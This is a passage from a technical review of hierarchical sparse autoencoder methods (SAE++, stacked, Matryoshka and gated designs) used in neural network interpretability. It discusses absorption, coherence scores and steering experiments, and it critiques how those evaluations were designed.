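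The second SAE's latents were hard to interpret because the inputs that activated them most strongly were tokens such as "that" and closing brackets. Claflin looked for latents that responded to texts written to vary in formality and emotion, then set the most sensitive one to different values. This produced the interaction effect reported earlier, measured on twelve chosen words. Changing a latent that had not responded to the texts produced no such effect. The experiment suggests that at least one of the 7,500 latents affects how formality and emotion combine, but it does not show what the others mean.

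### Training both levels together on decoder directions

Zhao and colleagues call their method CSAE in one version of the paper and SAE++ in another. Like a meta-SAE, its second level learns to rebuild the first level's decoder directions. The difference is that both levels train at the same time, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A}\|d_j - \hat{d}_j\|_2^2,$$

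plus any sparsity penalties. Here $A$ is the set of first-level latents that fire in the current batch, $\hat{d}_j$ is the second level's reconstruction of direction $d_j$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Restricting the sum to $A$ saves computation and keeps dead latents out of the second level's training data.

The second term also changes the first level by pulling each direction towards its reconstruction. Levinson's decomposability penalty pushes directions away from whatever the second SAE can rebuild, because Levinson wants latents without simpler parts, while Zhao and colleagues want latents that form groups. In the earlier absorption example, SAE++ would rotate "short" towards the "starts with S" direction it shares with other children, which could make absorption worse. This follows from the loss and is not a measured effect.

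Zhao and colleagues tested the method on models that process both images and text: Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. They took activations from the image-processing layers of the first two and from a language layer of LLaVA. The first level had 20,000 latents, with six active per input, and the second had 10,000, with two active per direction.

In a training run on Qwen3-VL, the second level's error fell more than 400-fold between 13 million and 500 million tokens. If the first-level directions kept a roughly constant length, two second-level latents could eventually reconstruct almost any of them. By comparison, Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's directions. If the lengths were free to change, some of the drop in error may have come from the directions getting shorter.

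This reorganisation had little effect on reconstruction. With six active latents, the first level explained 99.54% of the variance on ImageNet photographs, compared with 99.52% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly more with three or twelve active latents.

### The bottleneck of stacked autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues trained the second autoencoder on decoder directions partly because they expected training on codes to fail. The "bottleneck" they describe is a limit on how many different codes a sparser second stage can reproduce. In their experiment, the first stage can activate about $9 \times 10^{22}$ different sets of six latents, while the second stage can activate only $5 \times 10^7$ different pairs.

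The activation sizes of the two latents also carry information, so counting pairs isn't enough to prove the limit. The proof considers codes in which six latents fire equally strongly. If $B$ is the maximum length of a code, any two such codes with different active latents are more than $B/2$ apart. If the second stage reconstructs each to within $B/8$, the reconstructions are at least $B/4$ apart, so the second-stage codes behind them must differ by some minimum distance too. Only a limited number of codes with two active latents can be that far apart. For up to eight active first-stage latents, accurate reconstruction of every code is therefore impossible if

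$$\log\binom{m_2}{k_2} + k_2 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{8RL}{B}\right) < \log\binom{m_1}{k_1},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the widths, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of active latents, $R$ is the maximum length of a second-stage code, and $L$ is the most by which the second decoder can stretch a distance. With the experiment's settings, the inequality holds unless $RL/B$ exceeds about five million, so the theorem does apply to the stack they trained.

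The theorem rules out accurate reconstruction of every possible code, but a useful second stage doesn't need that. A training set of 500 million tokens contains at most 500 million different codes. If six latents always fire together in the same proportions, one second-stage latent can reproduce all six, and a second stage is supposed to find such recurring patterns. The theorem also counts errors in the code, many of which have little effect in activation space when decoder directions overlap. Zhao and colleagues say that their theory identifies possible failures but doesn't prove that stacking always fails.

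SAE++ avoids the limit because its second level describes each first-level direction separately, using two latents for each. Describing an input with six active first-level latents can therefore take up to twelve second-level latents, while the stack is limited to two.

### How the stacked autoencoder performed

To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues assigned each first-level latent to a second-level parent. They represented each first-level latent by the average embedding of the images that activate it, weighted by activation, and calculated the average cosine similarity between latents with the same parent. They call this score hierarchical monosemanticity (HMS). A score near 1 means latents with the same parent respond to similar images.

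The table shows HMS scores averaged over four image collections. The baseline in the first column consists of two TopK SAEs with 20,000 and 10,000 latents, both trained on the original activations. It links their latents by how often they fire together.

| Model | Two separate TopK SAEs | Stacked SAE | Matryoshka SAE | SAE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
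| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The stack scored below SAE++ in all twelve combinations of model and image dataset. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, the stack scored 0.33 and SAE++ scored 0.78. The gap was largest on COCO with the same model, where the stack scored 0.14 and SAE++ scored 0.98.

However, the stack did better than the two separate SAEs in seven of the twelve combinations and had a higher average. This comparison is close to the single-SAE control proposed earlier for synthetic data. The results show that training on codes produces less coherent groups than methods designed to organise the decoder directions, but they don't show that it is worse than not stacking.

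The stack may also have been poorly trained. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, only 10% of its first-level latents belonged to a group of two or more, compared with 57% for SAE++. The remaining roughly 18,000 were either dead or the only child of their parent. Each only child has its own parent, and the second level had fewer than 10,000 latents left to be parents, so at least 8,200 first-level latents (41%) must have been dead.

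Another result makes small differences between the stack and the separate SAEs hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues discarded each method's own groups and clustered the first-level directions with the same standard algorithm. If the stack's first level was an ordinary frozen TopK SAE, it should have scored about the same as the TopK baseline. On ImageNet, the stack scored 0.31 and the baseline 0.16 with Qwen3-VL, while with Gemma-3 the stack scored 0.17 and the baseline 0.35. Either the stack's two levels influenced each other during training, or the score varies considerably between runs.

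### What the coherence score rewards

The clustering test also helps separate two possible sources of SAE++'s advantage: its first-level directions and its method of grouping them. The next table shows the results of that test alongside those of a test in which Zhao and colleagues stopped the second level from influencing the first. All scores are for ImageNet with Qwen3-VL.

| First-level directions | Grouped by clustering | Grouped by a second SAE |
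|---|---|---|
| Trained without influence from a second level | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Trained jointly | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A second SAE finds much more coherent groups of ordinary directions than clustering does. Joint training makes the directions so easy to group that clustering works nearly as well as a second SAE. The ordinary directions in the two columns come from different training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

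High coherence may partly reflect duplicate latents. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, the median SAE++ group score was 0.9999, and the median group had four latents. Distinct concepts, such as the "truck" and "jeep" latents that Zhao and colleagues present as a successful group, are unlikely to have such similar average images. Latents would have such similar averages if they fired on the same images, or on so many images that their averages approached that of the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't penalise duplicated concepts. The joint loss may even encourage duplicates, since a second-level latent can rebuild several identical directions as easily as one.

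### Matryoshka autoencoders

Other designs learn general and specific latents in a single SAE, without training a second stage on the first one's output. One is the Matryoshka SAE, introduced earlier, which reconstructs its input from nested subsets of its latents. In the form given by Zhao and colleagues, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\Big\|x - \Big(\sum_{j \le m_t} z_j d_j + b\Big)\Big\|_2^2, \qquad m_1 < m_2 < \dots$$

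The smallest subset discourages absorption. Suppose it contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the subset reconstructs neither feature. With the frequencies and strengths used earlier, full absorption would raise the subset's average squared error from 0.05 to 0.10, even though the complete SAE still reconstructs the input perfectly. The drawback is hedging, as in the earlier single-latent example.

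The nesting did not noticeably harm reconstruction in the ImageNet comparison above, although Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well in synthetic data.

Zhao and colleagues object that in a Matryoshka SAE, an error in an early latent also affects every larger subset of latents. Their proof assumes perpendicular directions and a linear reconstruction. Once they correct for counting the same error several times, each faulty direction contributes exactly 2 to the error in a Matryoshka SAE and at most 2 in SAE++. The proof therefore shows that Matryoshka SAEs repeat errors, but not that they make more errors than SAE++.

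### Gated parents and children

Muchane and colleagues, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, whose latents can fire only when the top-level latent does. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, describe a version inspired by this design:

1. The top-level encoder reads the activation and keeps the $k$ largest latents.
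2. For each of these, a separate encoder reads the same activation and keeps the $k_s$ largest child latents.
3. The decoder adds up the contributions of all active parents and children.

The children receive the original input rather than the parent's activation or the top level's reconstruction, so the top level only determines which children can fire and doesn't limit the information available to them.

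The gate prevents a child from firing without its parent, which rules out complete absorption between the two, but it does not force the parent to represent the general property. On the word "short", the parent could fire at 0.1 and contribute a tenth of the "starts with S" direction, while the child supplied the other nine tenths along with its own feature. The parent would then act mainly as a switch for the child, yet the reconstruction would still be exact and a TopK rule would not penalise this split.

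According to Muchane and colleagues, the SAE needs a "causal inner product" to learn meaningful features. This is a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Researchers usually derive it from the language model's output vocabulary.

Hill and colleagues used their version on image classifiers, where it had to find ingredients and their variants, such as "apple" and "red apple", without labels. They measured accuracy as the probability that an image with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants. These averages include only latents that had already matched a known property with a score above 0.7, so they don't show how many latents were meaningless.

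*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) places its levels in different layers of the language model. It works backwards from the output, training the sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next layer. The target is a sparse code, as in a second stage trained on codes, but it comes from a later layer. A link between two latents may therefore reflect a computation by the model rather than a grouping of latents within one activation.

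### A test of whether the hierarchies are meaningful

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared several of these designs using the same measures. They trained SAEs on the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and on image activations from the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B. They used the gated SAE's built-in parent-child pairs. For the other designs, they linked two latents if one was usually active when the other was. The table shows the measures for the CLIP hierarchies, averaged over training runs.

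| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 |
| Gated | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 |

In a good hierarchy, parents are more general than their children. Grandien and colleagues used the similarity of the images that activate a latent to estimate how specific it is. An ordinary TopK SAE did well on this measure, and the children of each parent were also similar to one another. The SAE's latents therefore have some hierarchy, even though it was not trained to produce one.

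The designs meant to create a hierarchy had mixed results. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested widths, did about as well as random pairs at placing general latents above specific ones. The version with nested sparsity limits trains reconstructions with different numbers of active latents. It produced the deepest hierarchy, and its parents and children fired together more consistently. One of its groups contained birds, with chickens divided further into roosters, hens and eggs, but the group also included angels.

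In the test of generality, the gated SAE's children always fired with their parents, as the gate requires, but hardly any were more specific than their parents, and some had no clear meaning. This is strong evidence that forcing latents to fire together doesn't give them a sensible relationship. The result may not carry over to language models, however, because the image models tested, CLIP and DINOv2, lack the output vocabulary normally used to define the causal inner product.

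The comparison did not include Luo and colleagues' hierarchical SAE, which learns several SAEs together with the relations between their latents. According to Grandien and colleagues, it does this by imposing structural constraints and perturbing features. Luo and colleagues tested it with their own measures of consistency and joint firing, so its results are not directly comparable.

### Soft absorption

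Grandien and colleagues also identified a milder form of absorption, which they call soft absorption. The parent latent still fires alongside the child, but more weakly as the child gets stronger. This form persisted in the gated and Matryoshka SAEs.

The earlier model of absorption predicts this behaviour. With the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$, a parent latent fires at

$$z_1 = \max(a_1 - \delta a_2,\ 0),$$

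where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths of the parent and child features. If $\delta = 0.5$ and the parent feature always has strength 1, the parent latent fires at 0.75 when the child has strength 0.5, at 0.5 when the child has strength 1, and not at all when the child has strength 2. The last case is ordinary, or hard, absorption.

While absorption is soft, the parent latent still fires, and a second-stage encoder could recover the parent's true strength, $z_1 + \delta a_2$, by adding the right share of the child's activation to $z_1$. But training on codes rewards reproducing the weakened $z_1$ rather than correcting it. The reconstruction contains the parent feature at full strength, so a second stage trained on reconstructions doesn't need this correction, although its own sparsity rule can lead to absorption again.

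Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with more active latents and consistent hierarchies might be more useful than a sparser one. Such an SAE would also help a second autoencoder trained on its codes, which could learn from parent and child latents that are active together.

### What can stand in for recovery

Substituting a reconstruction into the language model tests whether it preserves what the model uses. Testing a second stage requires at least two substitutions, one with the first stage's $\hat{x}$ and one with the final output $\tilde{x}$. The further rise in the model's prediction loss when $\tilde{x}$ replaces $\hat{x}$ measures the effect of adding the second stage. Gurnee's control is useful here too. Adding a random error of the same size as $\hat{x} - \tilde{x}$ to $\hat{x}$ would show whether the second stage loses unusually important content. But a good result doesn't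 imply that the second stage has recovered the features. In the colours and shapes example, latents for features and latents for combinations both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the model would behave identically with either.

Probing can distinguish these two cases if it uses only one latent at a time. The "blue square" latent identifies blue inputs with 78% accuracy, compared with 67% from always answering "not blue". A second-stage "blue" latent would reach 100%. A probe that can add up several latents already reaches 100% on the first stage, so it would show no improvement. Single-latent probes are therefore better at detecting whether the second stage has combined a feature that was split across several first-stage latents into one. However, they work only for labelled properties, and a wider SAE is more likely to contain a good match by chance.

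Automated descriptions cover latents that have no labels. They can show that a second-stage latent responds to something recognisable, but a composed latent can be just as easy to describe. Claflin's results show the opposite risk, since a latent can affect the model's output even if its strongest inputs have no obvious meaning.

Steering tests whether a latent affects what the model does. Zhao and colleagues chose ten second-level concepts and set all the first-level latents in each concept's group to three times their usual activation. Four language models then judged whether the concept appeared in Qwen3-VL's captions for photographs. In a separate test, they set the same latents to large negative values to remove a concept from captions that already mentioned it.

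| Intervention | Concept added | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matched Matryoshka latents | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single latent in the SAE++ group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Changing the whole group worked better than changing its best member alone, which suggests that the second level had collected latents with related effects. However, changing several latents usually changes the activation more than changing one, so a fairer comparison would give both interventions the same total size. The design of the comparison with Matryoshka favoured SAE++, because Zhao and colleagues took the concepts from SAE++ groups and then looked for the closest Matryoshka latents.

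Steering also can't establish that a latent is one of the model's own features. Adding a "blue square" direction to an activation strengthens both the blue and square components, so it could change the output predictably even if the model represents the two properties separately.
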